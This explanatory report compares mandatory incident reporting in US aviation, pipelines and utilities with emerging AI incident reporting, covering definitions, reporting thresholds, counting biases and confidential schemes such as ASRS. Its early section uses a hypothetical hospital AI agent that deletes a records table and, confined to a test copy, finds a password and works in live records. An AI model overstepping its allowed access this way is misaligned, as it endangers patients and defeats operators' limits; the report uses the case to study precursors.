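# Mandatory incident reporting in aviation, oil and utilities compared with AI incident reporting

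## Incidents, precursors and what makes them countable

In incident reporting, companies notify a government agency, a safety body or the public of accidents, and sometimes of failures that could have caused one. American airlines, pipeline operators, power utilities and chemical plants have been legally required to do so for decades. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, were first legally required to do so in 2025. Comparing these industries raises the question of which warning events an outsider can count at an airline or a pipeline company, and which at an AI developer. An outsider is anyone without privileged access to the company or its regulator, such as a journalist, an investor or someone who lives near a pipeline.

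Five federal agencies appear repeatedly in the American record. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents independently of the regulators. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) writes and enforces safety rules for pipelines, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does the same for most workplaces. The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at refineries and chemical plants. It can recommend changes but cannot issue fines.

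PHMSA's *Data & Statistics* page provides the incident reports that pipeline operators have submitted since 1970. By contrast, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public collections of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions. Even a long record of reports does not by itself measure safety, because the number of entries can double in a year when nothing became more dangerous.

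### Accident, incident, near miss, precursor

In ordinary use, an accident is an event that does serious harm. Under the NTSB's rule, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations), an aircraft accident must involve a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between boarding and disembarking. The Concorde crash of 2000 is an example. A hypothetical AI counterpart could occur at a hospital where an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software, maintains the medication records. The agent wipes a table, a nurse works from an outdated copy, and a patient dies.

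An incident is an unwanted event that meets a written definition, which need not require harm. The NTSB defines an incident as an occurrence, other than an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". Operators must immediately notify the NTSB of certain listed events, including in-flight fires, even if no one is hurt. If an AI agent deletes a table of hospital records and staff restore it from a backup within the hour, the deletion is still an incident under a hospital policy that defines any unplanned loss of records as one.

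A near miss caused no reportable harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. *Aviation Safety* (Dillingham, 2008), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a SkyWest commuter jet that landed at Fresno, California, and came within 15 feet of another aircraft still on the runway. In the hospital example, a near miss occurs when the agent issues the deletion command and an engineer who happens to be watching cancels it.

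Precursor is the widest of the four terms. It covers any event or condition that tends to come before a serious accident, including near misses, equipment failures and small releases. A hydraulic failure that leaves an airliner with only one working system is a precursor even if the plane lands normally. It was also a precursor when the hospital's agent, confined to a test copy of the records, found a password and began working in the live records. This was a containment failure, an event in which an AI agent acts outside the environment or limits its operator set. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) places near misses at the severe end of the range of precursors, where one more event would have led to an accident.

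The reporting threshold is the level of harm, damage or release above which a report becomes compulsory. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) warns that a high threshold misses significant events, especially ones nobody anticipated, while a low one overwhelms the agency with false alarms and persuades people that the system is worthless. It also says that a precise definition of reportable precursors may be impossible for new or immature technologies. This is a problem for AI, where definitions already differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", with the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy body, which requires that harm has occurred. The cancelled deletion at the hospital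 would therefore qualify for the database but not meet the OECD's definition.

### Why outsiders want the counts

Accidents are too rare to show a change in safety quickly. Suppose an airline averages one serious accident every ten years, then cuts maintenance under commercial pressure and doubles its risk. Its chance of getting through the next year without a serious accident falls only from about 90 per cent to about 82 per cent, so anyone who waits for a crash will most likely see no accidents and a better profit margin. If the airline also has 400 precursors a year and those double too, the increase to 800 is far too large to be explained by chance.

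The National Academy of Engineering committee made the same case in general terms: precursors are more common than accidents, so their trend can show that safety is getting worse while accidents are still too few to show it. This holds only if precursors rise and fall with accident risk, which has to be checked against data. Where they do, an investor or a journalist could use the count to see whether a company is sacrificing safety for growth. A rush to release models could reduce an AI developer's testing just as a fare war reduces an airline's maintenance, and at first neither reduction would show in the accident record.

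### Recording, reporting and publishing

People use "mandatory reporting" for three things. The first is a duty to record, which requires a company to write down an event and keep the record. The second is a duty to report, which requires the company to tell the government. The third is publication, which makes the information available to everyone else and is not guaranteed by either duty.

Under the NTSB's rule, an operator must notify the Board immediately of an accident or a notifiable incident, and must keep all its records and internal memoranda on the event until the Board releases it from that obligation. It must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for an incident only if the Board asks for one. The airline may therefore have extensive records of a harmless in-flight fire while the Board has little more than a notification.

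*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists these as separate criteria: an official reporting channel, a legal obligation to report, explicit coverage of near misses, and published official records of specific incidents. A government can meet any one of them and fail the rest. Some jurisdictions now require developers of frontier models to notify authorities of certain events, most of them severe. These requirements do not cover most near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses.

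### The counting identity

Between an event and an outsider's spreadsheet lie several steps, and events drop out at each one. In symbols:

**published count = activity × true event rate × share detected × share reported × share published**

Activity is the amount of flying, pumping or computing, measured in flights, pipeline miles or agent runs. The true event rate is the number of events meeting the definition per unit of activity, whether or not anyone notices them. The three shares are the fraction of these events that somebody detects, the fraction of detected events reported to the body that counts them, and the fraction of reported events that the body publishes. The equation is true by definition, so it isn't evidence of anything by itself. It is useful because only the true event rate measures safety, but outsiders normally see only the published count.

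The share of incidents that people report can be very small even where everyone means well. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) describes a Dutch chemical plant whose no-blame near-miss scheme received about two reports a day. Operators on one shift were asked to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 mistakes of their own that they had caught and corrected, and said they would have reported three of them to the scheme. None mentioned fear or shame. They thought a mistake with no lasting effect held no lesson, or that the scheme was not meant for such mistakes. Yet they judged that the mistakes could have ended as badly as the events the scheme normally received. The sample is small and covers one type of event, but a share of 9 per cent at a plant with a good reporting culture is a strong reason not to take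 near-miss counts literally.

A hypothetical AI developer illustrates the effect on trends. In its first quarter, its agents complete a million runs, 200 of which contain an event that meets the definition. Monitoring catches half of those events, staff report 40 per cent of what monitoring catches, and the company publishes half of what staff report, so the published count is 20. The other rows change one or two factors at a time.

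| Next quarter | Runs | True events per million runs | Detected | Reported | Published | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 million | 200 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Better monitoring, more candid staff | 1 million | 200 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40 |
| Twice the use | 2 million | 200 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40 |
| Twice the danger | 1 million | 400 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40 |
| Twice the danger, half the candour | 1 million | 400 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20 |

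The count doubles in three of these quarters, but the agents became more dangerous in only one of them. The bottom row is worse, because the danger also doubled there while the published figure did not change.

In the year to September 2012, the FAA's count of aircraft that came closer together than the rules allow rose from 1,895 to 4,394, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The agency had stopped punishing controllers who admitted errors, introduced automated detection at some facilities and changed some of its definitions. Officials told reporters that comparisons with earlier years would be misleading (WTVR, 2013), which was a fair point but also suited the agency.

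The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) gives enough detail to break down a smaller jump two years earlier. Reported controller errors rose by 653 between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887, and the FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting. But 136 of the additional errors came from the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where errors rose from 353 to 489 even though detection had changed little, because these centres had used automatic detection for years. Another 147 came from southern California, where the FAA withdrew a waiver for closely spaced landings and reclassified landings made under it as errors. The remaining 370 could reflect more danger, more candid reporting or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the published totals. The increase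 at the high-altitude centres is also a count rather than a rate, so it does not account for changes in traffic.

### Four tests of a count

To infer the true event rate from a published count, an outsider has to hold the other factors constant or be able to measure them. This requirement leads to four tests.

Incident counts can be compared over time only if they use the same definition. In October 2007 the FAA adopted an international definition of a runway incursion, which includes a lone aircraft or vehicle on a runway where it should not be. For the nine months that followed, Dillingham reported 293 incursions under the old definition and 712 under the new one. To make earlier years comparable, FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009) re-estimated them under the new definition and found a rise of 13 per cent, from 892 incursions in fiscal 2007 to 1,009 in fiscal 2008.

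Unlike a runway incident, an AI failure can recur across many deployments of one model, and Sidhu and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or many. Until somebody decides, a fault in a model that ten thousand companies use could add either one or ten thousand to the count. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a safety argument before release and then report any event that weakens a claim in it. This would include harmless precursors, as the aviation and nuclear rules do, and would suit an agency that wants early warning. It would be a poor basis for counting, because the definition of an incident would vary from company to company, and Ortega concedes that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible in their safety arguments.

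Incidents can be counted more reliably when detection does not depend on the firm's goodwill. Investigators found in 2005, and again in 2008, that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth approach control facility had deliberately misclassified controller errors to keep the number down. Radar that flags every loss of separation makes this harder. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the log of its actions, which the developer or its customer usually holds. Even a company willing to report incidents can miss some. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, raised 38.3 per cent of incidents. Voluntary reports are still useful. The FAA recommends the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential scheme that NASA runs for pilots and other aviation workers, for finding hazards, but advises against inferring trends from it.

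A **denominator** is the amount of activity by which an outsider divides the count to get a rate. Serious runway incursions fell from 24 in fiscal 2007 to 23 in fiscal 2008, up to mid-September, but traffic fell faster, and Dillingham showed that the rate rose from 0.39 to 0.41 per million takeoffs and landings. Counts of AI agent incidents are likely to mislead in the opposite direction, because use is growing so quickly that a count without the number of agent runs, or a similar measure, would mostly track sales.

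The identity applies to each company separately, and an industry total can stay flat while one firm deteriorates and the others improve. Publishing records that name the company lets outsiders see this. The inspector general's auditors could trace the southern California reclassification because they had figures for each facility, and ten facilities accounted for 60 per cent of the national increase. However, the Aviation Safety Reporting System removes everything that could identify the people involved before a report enters its public database, because people write more freely when nobody can trace the report to them. A regulator that publishes names may be able to compare firms better but receive fewer reports.

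## Aviation: accident reports, equipment failures and near misses, 1967 to 2026

American aviation handles this trade-off by keeping two sets of records. Airlines report accidents and equipment failures under their own names, while pilots, mechanics and controllers can report their own mistakes to a separate body that removes their names. People usually underestimate how much the confidential records depend on the compulsory ones.

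### Immediate notice to the NTSB

The NTSB began work in 1967. Its notification rule, Part 830 of title 49 in the eCFR, covers accidents and a list of serious incidents, and most entries on the list involve no injury. An operator must notify the Board immediately when a flight control malfunctions or when more than half of the cockpit displays go blank. An airline must also notify the Board if its crew takes off from the wrong runway or lands on a taxiway, even an empty one.

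The list also includes near misses. Airliners carry equipment that tracks other aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend when one comes too close. The operator must notify the Board if the pilot had to follow that instruction to avert a substantial risk of collision. These instructions are meant to prevent midair collisions like the one near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, according to the NTSB. Airlines must also report any runway incursion in which somebody had to act immediately to avoid a crash.

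These near-miss entries date from 2010, when the Board added six types of incident to the list. Another of the six is engine failures that throw out debris anywhere but through the exhaust. Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements for Aircraft* (2010), a law firm's note to its clients, says the Board added these because investigators had lost critical evidence when they were notified late. The FAA already required notice of engine failures, but the Board wanted to be notified directly, and the firm warned operators not to assume that telling the FAA was enough.

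The list does not cover two private planes that nearly collide on a runway, because its runway entry applies only to airlines. Its entry on collision alerts applies only to flights on an instrument flight plan, and the operator must judge for itself whether the manoeuvre made in response was necessary. For events on the list, the duty to keep records covers flight data, cockpit voice and maintenance recordings, so a two-minute phone call reporting an event can lead to a full reconstruction of it. The Board last changed the list in December 2015, and that version was still in force in October 2026.

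### Equipment failures

Airlines' duty to report equipment failures to the FAA slightly predates the NTSB. It is part of a set of rules, the eCFR's *Records and Reports*, that first appeared on December 31, 1964. Section 121.703 requires airlines to file a service difficulty report for 17 kinds of failure, including false fire warnings in flight, brakes that lose force on the ground, corrosion beyond the accepted limit, and an emergency slide that fails during a training exercise. Airlines must also report any other defect that, in their opinion, has endangered or may endanger an aircraft.

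This threshold is much lower than the NTSB's. If an airliner shuts down one engine after ingesting a bird and lands normally on the other, the airline must report the shutdown to the FAA. It does not have to notify the NTSB unless the engine threw out debris or something else on the NTSB's list happened, because the list's entry on lost thrust covers only failures of two or more engines.

Each report covers 24 hours from 9 a.m., and the airline then has 96 hours to submit it, or slightly longer over a weekend or holiday. The airline may not withhold a report because its investigation is incomplete, and must send a supplement when it learns more. A separate monthly summary covers engines removed early and flights interrupted by lesser mechanical problems. The FAA last amended section 121.703 in December 2022, so this duty, like the NTSB's list, did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

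Manufacturers have their own duty under section 21.3 of the same title. The official text from GPO (2014), the government's printing office, requires them to tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure occurred. They need not report failures that they attribute to improper maintenance or use, or that someone else has already reported to the FAA.

The 24-hour deadline starts when the company determines that it must report a failure, which may be long after the failure occurred. FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* describes how the company first collects and investigates safety events, then decides which of them it has to report. A slow investigation therefore does not make a report late, and a company that decides a fault is not reportable has no deadline. In 2017, Boeing decided that it did not have to report a fault that kept a cockpit alert from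 working on most 737 MAX aircraft.

### Runway incursions, from A to D

Since 2012 an FAA order has also required air traffic staff to file a mandatory occurrence report when they see or suspect any of a list of events, including aircraft that come closer together than the rules allow and aircraft on the wrong runway. An airline cannot keep these events out of the count, because air traffic staff file the reports.

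*Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* (Healey, Debban and colleagues, 2026) gives the FAA's definition of a runway incursion, which covers any aircraft, vehicle or pedestrian wrongly inside a runway's protected area. The report's database covers about 520 airports with civilian control towers, but most American public airports have no tower.

The FAA sorts runway incursions into four categories. In Category A, the aircraft narrowly avoided a collision. In Category B, separation decreased and there was a significant potential for collision. In Category C, there was ample time or distance to avoid a collision. In Category D, a single aircraft, vehicle or person was in the wrong place, with no immediate consequence. The "serious" incursions in most headlines are those in Categories A and B.

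Ryan's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024, with pilots at fault in nearly 62 per cent of them. An FAA notice gave a 2025 total of over 1,600, about 1 per cent lower, and a 44 per cent rise in serious incursions (Categories A and B). A 1 per cent drop from 1,758 would give about 1,740, so either the notice rounded loosely or the figures have different baselines. The notice gave no number for serious incursions, so Ryan inferred 13 from the nine in fiscal 2024, while pointing out that the notice did not specify whether it meant fiscal or calendar years.

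A rise from nine to 13 serious incursions is weak evidence that runways became more dangerous. If 22 serious incursions fell at random across two equally dangerous years, the second year would get 13 or more about a quarter of the time. The Flight Safety Foundation (2018) reported a larger change in earlier counts, from 19 serious incursions in fiscal 2016 to eight in fiscal 2017. The starting figure is also uncertain. Broderick, in *U.S. Runway Safety Improved In 2024, FAA Data Shows*, counted seven serious incursions for 2024, and a 44 per cent rise from seven would make ten.

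NBAA (2025), the business aviation association, reported from FAA statistics that runway incursions fell from 33.5 per million takeoffs and landings in 2023 to 29.5 in 2024, the latest year with published rates. The rate of serious incursions fell from 0.400 to 0.124. The overall rate is based on well over a thousand events a year, so chance cannot explain much of its fall. The 69 per cent drop in the serious rate is larger but is based on only a handful of events, so more of it could be due to chance.

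Outsiders can also look up the runway incursions at each airport, with their severity ratings, in a public list that FAA's *Runway Incursion Mitigation (RIM) Program* directs readers to. AVweb's *Study Finds Runway Incursion Hotspots at U.S. Airports* describes an analysis of FAA data for 2021 to 2024, which found that eight airports accounted for nearly a third of the serious incursions. DeKalb–Peachtree near Atlanta, Chicago Midway and North Las Vegas had the most incursions of all kinds, though these totals are not adjusted for how much traffic each airport handles.

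The FAA also runs a programme that uses these records to find badly designed taxiways. Healey and colleagues report that 98 places had 77 per cent fewer incursions a year on average after airports changed the layout or markings, or took other measures. However, a place qualifies for the programme by having three or more incursions in one year, or an average of at least one a year over ten years. Places chosen after a bad year tend to have fewer incursions later even if nothing is changed, so the 77 per cent probably overstates the effect of the work. This is less of a problem for places that qualified on the ten-year average.

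In March 2025 the inspector general found that the FAA had no integrated approach to analysing runway incursion data across the agency, according to AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025). Most of the analysis concerned individual airports, which makes it hard to spot a risk emerging at many of them at once.

The changes of 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned detection. In March 2026 an Air Canada jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck, and both pilots died. A bill that followed in August would improve training for airport drivers and bring tracking technology to more airports (Daleo, 2026, *Bipartisan Airport Runway Safety Bill Clears Senate Committee*). It had cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by mid-September but was not yet law. The same week the FAA switched on the 100th of 220 planned systems that show controllers where aircraft are on the ground (AirPro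 News, 2026, *FAA Activates 100th Surface Awareness Initiative System*). These systems should also catch some incursions that controllers would have missed, which would raise the published total.

### Flight 514 and the NASA system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators found that a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

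The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Its analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

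According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It removes everything else that could identify those involved and eventually destroys the original report.

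The reporter also gets a safe harbour, a legal promise that prompt, candid reporting will limit or remove a penalty. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not fine a person or suspend their certificate for a violation if they report it to NASA within ten days of committing it, or of the day they knew or should have known about it. The violation must be inadvertent, and the person must have had no earlier violation in the past five years. The promise excludes accidents, crimes and events that reveal a lack of competence. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can still record a finding that the person broke the rules. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

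NASA has no authority to fix hazards, so it passes them on to whoever can. In 2023, reports led it to warn the FAA that two charts showed aircraft circling a navigation beacon near South Bend, Indiana, in different directions. The FAA office responsible confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by October. A discrepancy like this need not break a rule or damage an aircraft, so it could easily have stayed out of the compulsory reports. By April 2026 NASA had issued over 8,150 such alerts. It also credits ASRS with a large part in the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical stages of flight, though this is NASA's account of its own programme.

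### Airline programmes and the shared database

Airlines have run their own confidential reporting programs, called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), since the 1990s. An employee reports to the company, and a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If the committee accepts it, the employee is largely safe from punishment unless they broke the rules deliberately or committed a crime.

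In flight data monitoring, an airline downloads the recordings of ordinary flights and searches them for warning signs, such as an approach flown too fast or a turn made too steeply. This can reveal a risky approach that the crew did not notice or did not report. American airlines do this voluntarily, and an FAA rule bars the agency from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

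Since 2007 the FAA and the industry have pooled much of this material in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system. The FAA lists runway incursions by airport on the public ASIAS website, but the pooled airline reports and flight data are confidential. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot look up a named competitor, and outsiders cannot see the pooled data for any airline.

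Two federal statutes limit the disclosure of voluntary safety reports. Section 40123 of title 49, enacted in 1996, forbids the FAA to disclose voluntarily supplied safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from supplying it. In 2012 Congress added section 44735, which exempts ASAP reports and monitored flight data from freedom of information requests. This exemption covers only material that no other law requires the company to submit, so an airline cannot hide a compulsory report by also sending it through a voluntary programme.

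### Counting voluntary reports

The voluntary programmes receive very large numbers of reports. ASRS received about 400 a month at the start and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total. It receives roughly sixty times as many reports a year as the annual number of runway incursions, although many of the reports concern much less serious matters.

Most ASRS reports come through the airlines' own reporting systems, so growth in the total is weak evidence of a change in safety. In a 2025 filing, NASA estimated that ASRS could receive up to 126,000 reports a year. Of these, 107,100 would be copies of employee reports forwarded by airlines, 18,660 would come through NASA's website and 240 would arrive on paper. About 85 per cent of the intake therefore depends on which airlines have set up a data link and how readily their staff use the company's form. If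 one more large airline connected its system, the ASRS total could rise by thousands without any change in safety. The total also varies with the amount of flying, and it fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

Counting incidents from the public database is even harder. NASA roughly classifies every report, but it fully analyses only some and enters only those in the database. It also merges several reports of one event into a single record. A search for runway incursions therefore doesn't show how many happened or how many were reported. The database is good for learning how a type of mistake happens, and people use it for this. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA's staff ran 34 searches for the NTSB and 12 for the media.

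ASAP totals have the same weakness. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs an ASAP for charter companies. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), ACSF counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025, with the monthly figure falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF suggested quieter summer weather and safer flying as possible explanations, but added that members may simply have been reporting less. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, ACSF called a further decline over the year encouraging, but said it would watch for "Reporting Fatigue". The year's 2,079 reports described 1,458 events, so the programme's total also depends on whether an analyst counts reports or events.

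### Why people report

NASA lists "voluntary" first among ASRS's four founding principles, and the system's admirers tend to stress it too. But what would happen to a pilot who didn't report also matters a great deal.

If a jet crosses a runway without clearance and another that is about to land has to climb away, the airline must notify the NTSB and the controller must file an occurrence report. The FAA will rate the event and publish it under the airport's name. Ground radar, where the airport has it, shows where both aircraft were. The airline must also preserve the flight recorders, which hold the aircraft's movements and the crew's conversation. The captain is therefore unlikely to keep the event secret, but sending NASA a form within ten days could protect the captain's licence from suspension.

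If *p* is the chance that the FAA learns of a violation from another source and *S* is the penalty, the waiver is worth *p × S* to the pilot. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery and a 60-day suspension, for example, filing a report saves an expected 18 days of suspension. Filing takes about half an hour and adds no risk, because the FAA may not use the report against the person who wrote it. If nobody else could have seen the mistake, *p* is close to zero, so the waiver is worth almost nothing and the only remaining reason to report is to help other people.

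The FAA's 2021 circular preserves this incentive. The agency promises not to use ASRS reports for enforcement, but says it will act on violations it learns of from any other source. The programme also leaves all compulsory reporting requirements in place. If the FAA gave up those other sources, pilots would have little reason to fear a penalty, and so less reason to file a report to gain the waiver's protection.

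If this is right, people should voluntarily report mistakes that someone else could have seen more often than hidden ones. The evidence is suggestive at best. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots, whom controllers watch on radar, filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that ASRS received. Mechanics, whose mistakes can stay hidden behind a panel for months, filed 260. But the gap could have other causes, because the groups differ in size and their employers may not forward reports equally often.

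There is also evidence that people report for reasons other than fear of discovery. Many ASRS reports describe hazards such as a misleading chart or a faded marking, where the reporter did nothing wrong and needs no waiver. When NASA asked for public comments on its reporting programmes in 2025, it received 640, which it summarised as overwhelmingly supportive. But goodwill alone can produce very little reporting, as van der Schaaf and Kanse found at the Dutch chemical plant.

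ASRS has always operated alongside radar, flight recorders and compulsory reports, so the size of their effect is unknown. But United's near miss in 1974 shows that a warning can stay inside a company that isn't required to report it.

### Which records name the airline

Operator-level data are published records that name the company involved, so that outsiders can compare firms. In aviation, almost all of these data come from mandatory reporting.

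| Records | Compulsory? | Open to outsiders? | Names the airline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigations | Yes | Yes, for events the Board investigates | Yes |
| Service difficulty reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runway incursions | Yes, for air traffic staff | Yes | Listed by airport, not by airline |
| ASRS | No | A selection of reports | No |
| ASAP reports | No | Only totals that an organiser chooses to release | No |
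| Monitored flight data and pooled ASIAS data | No | No, apart from general findings | No |

Service difficulty reports are the closest thing to a public count of accident precursors at a named airline. Each report must give the operator, the aircraft's identification number and the flight number, and anyone can search the FAA's public database by operator. The Department of Transportation publishes each airline's number of flights, so an investor could calculate how many in-flight engine shutdowns an airline reports per 100,000 flights and track the rate from year to year.

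Comparing airlines by their report counts works better for some failures than for others. An in-flight engine shutdown is hard to miss or hide, so the reported count should be close to the true number. But an airline that inspects its aircraft more thoroughly will find more corrosion, and could look worse than a careless competitor with the same fleet. Older aircraft also produce more reports than new ones, so an outsider would need to compare airlines with fleets of a similar age.

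Even a regulator with named reports can fail to use them. Behm (2026) testified to the House of Representatives in March 2026 about repeated audits of how the FAA oversees airline maintenance. Inspectors who did not consistently review past records missed chances to find the cause of recurring violations. The auditors also found that inspectors at the FAA office overseeing SkyWest did not always follow the agency's guidance on handling violations, which could leave the airline unsure how serious a risk was.

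## Pipelines and power utilities, 1970 to 2026

To calculate an airline's rate of engine shutdowns, an investor has to combine failure reports from one database with flight totals from another. Pipeline operators send PHMSA both their failure counts and the totals needed to turn them into rates. A gas utility, for example, reports its leaks and its miles of pipe on the same annual form, and PHMSA publishes both under the company's name. Electric utilities report blackouts to the federal government and, in California, report small fires to the state. Nuclear plants report in enough detail for their regulator to estimate how close an event came to damaging the reactor core.

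### When a release becomes reportable

Federal reporting for gas pipelines began in January 1970 with a rule on "Telephonic notice of certain leaks", according to PHMSA's history of the reporting criteria. The current duties are in two parts of title 49. Part 191 covers gas (eCFR, *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline*, 2026). Part 195 has the equivalent rules for carbon dioxide and hazardous liquids, mainly crude oil and fuels (eCFR, *Annual, Accident, and Safety-Related Condition Reporting*, 2026). A reportable event is called an "incident" in Part 191 and an "accident" in Part 195, where it can include a five-gallon spill that injures nobody.

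| | Gas (Part 191) | Hazardous liquids (Part 195) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Any | Any |
| Injury | Any that requires a hospital stay | Any that requires a hospital stay |
| Property damage | $153,600 or more, excluding lost gas | More than $50,000, including clean-up and lost product |
| Volume released | 3 million cubic feet or more, if unintentional | 5 gallons or more, with an exception for some maintenance spills |
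| Fire or explosion | Only if the event meets another criterion | Any that the operator did not set intentionally |
| Telephone notice | Within one hour of confirmed discovery | Within one hour, but not for the least serious spills |
| Written report | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |

The gas damage threshold in the table took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings to Update, Clarify, or Amend the Federal Pipeline Safety Regulations* (Hainline, Olenchuk and Kim, 2026). Gas operators must also report the emergency shutdown of a liquefied gas plant or an underground gas storage facility, and any other event they judge significant.

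The one-hour deadline starts at "confirmed discovery", when the operator can reasonably determine, even from a preliminary evaluation of the information it has, that a reportable event has occurred. A pipeline company therefore cannot delay the call by investigating slowly, as an aircraft manufacturer can. The pipeline company must confirm or correct its first estimates within 48 hours.

The volume thresholds are very different. A gas leak of one cubic foot a minute would take more than five years to reach 3 million cubic feet, while a dripping valve on an oil pipeline could release five gallons in a day. The public record therefore includes many small liquid spills but very few small gas leaks, so the totals for liquid accidents and gas incidents are almost useless for judging which kind of pipeline is safer.

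Comparisons over time are also difficult because reporting thresholds have changed. In 1981 the Materials Transportation Bureau's *Transportation of Liquids by Pipeline* raised the damage threshold for liquids from $1,000 to $5,000. In 2002 regulators cut the volume threshold from 50 barrels (2,100 gallons) to five gallons, which brought many more spills into the count. For gas, according to PHMSA (2021), a November 2010 rule introduced the 3-million-cubic-foot criterion and stopped operators from counting the value of lost gas towards the damage threshold.

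PHMSA acknowledges in its *National Pipeline Performance Measures* that such changes have caused large shifts in the trend line for all reported incidents, so it also publishes trends for two narrower categories. A "serious" incident involves a death or an injury requiring a hospital stay. A "significant" incident meets that standard or involves a large liquid release, a fire from a liquid release, or at least $50,000 of costs in 1984 dollars. Using 1984 dollars keeps inflation from adding ever smaller incidents to the count. Both categories exclude gas utility incidents that began with a nearby fire or explosion.

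Liquid pipelines have averaged a little over 370 reportable accidents a year. PHMSA's *Industry Performance and Incident History* (2021) puts the length of these pipelines at 228,077 miles in 2020, so the national rate is about 1.6 accidents per 1,000 miles a year. API, the oil industry's main trade association, reported from PHMSA data that incidents fell by 22 per cent, or more than 80, between 2021 and 2025. These figures imply a fall from roughly 370 to 290, which is more than chance would normally produce. The main damage and volume thresholds for reporting did not change in those years.

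API also reported a 31 per cent fall in incidents per million barrels delivered, but this is less impressive because deliveries rose by 25 per cent between 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand for fuel, and 2024. That rise alone would have lowered the rate by 20 per cent.

### Faults that have not yet caused an accident

Operators must also report certain faults, called safety-related conditions, before they cause an accident. These include corrosion that has made a pipe wall too thin for its permitted pressure, a landslide that has strained a pipeline, and damage that impairs a high-pressure line. Operators must report within five working days of determining that the condition exists, and no more than ten working days after discovering it.

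The exceptions are broad. An operator usually does not have to report a fault it repairs before the deadline. It also does not have to report a fault more than 220 yards from any occupied building or outdoor gathering place, unless the pipe is within the right-of-way of a road or railway, or could spill liquid into a body of water.

Suppose a landslide strains a gas pipeline a hundred yards from a school. The operator must file a report if replacing the damaged section takes a month, but not if it finishes within the week. This gives operators a reason to repair quickly, which probably protects the school more than another database entry would. But the number of reports then depends partly on how slowly companies make repairs.

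The rules are stricter about excess pressure in gas transmission lines, the large pipes that carry gas over long distances. If the pressure exceeds the permitted maximum by more than the margin allowed for the control equipment to react, the operator must report it within five calendar days, even if the fault is corrected promptly. This makes near misses reportable, since the pipe may not have leaked. For liquid pipelines, the reporting threshold is 110 per cent of the maximum pressure.

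Outsiders comparing companies will find other measures easier to use than safety-related conditions. For gas pipelines, PHMSA publishes measures for individual operators based on incidents, leaks, immediate repairs, excavation damage and miles of higher-risk pipe, but none based on safety-related conditions.

### Leaks by cause, material and mileage

Gas utilities also report leaks too small to count as incidents. They must submit an annual report for the previous calendar year by 15 March, and liquid pipeline operators must submit theirs by 15 June. Gas utilities use a form, PHMSA (2024), to report how many leaks they eliminated or repaired, by cause, and how many of those were hazardous. They give separate counts for mains, which are shared pipes usually under a street, and for service lines, which connect mains to customers. They also report the miles of main by pipe material and by decade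 of installation.

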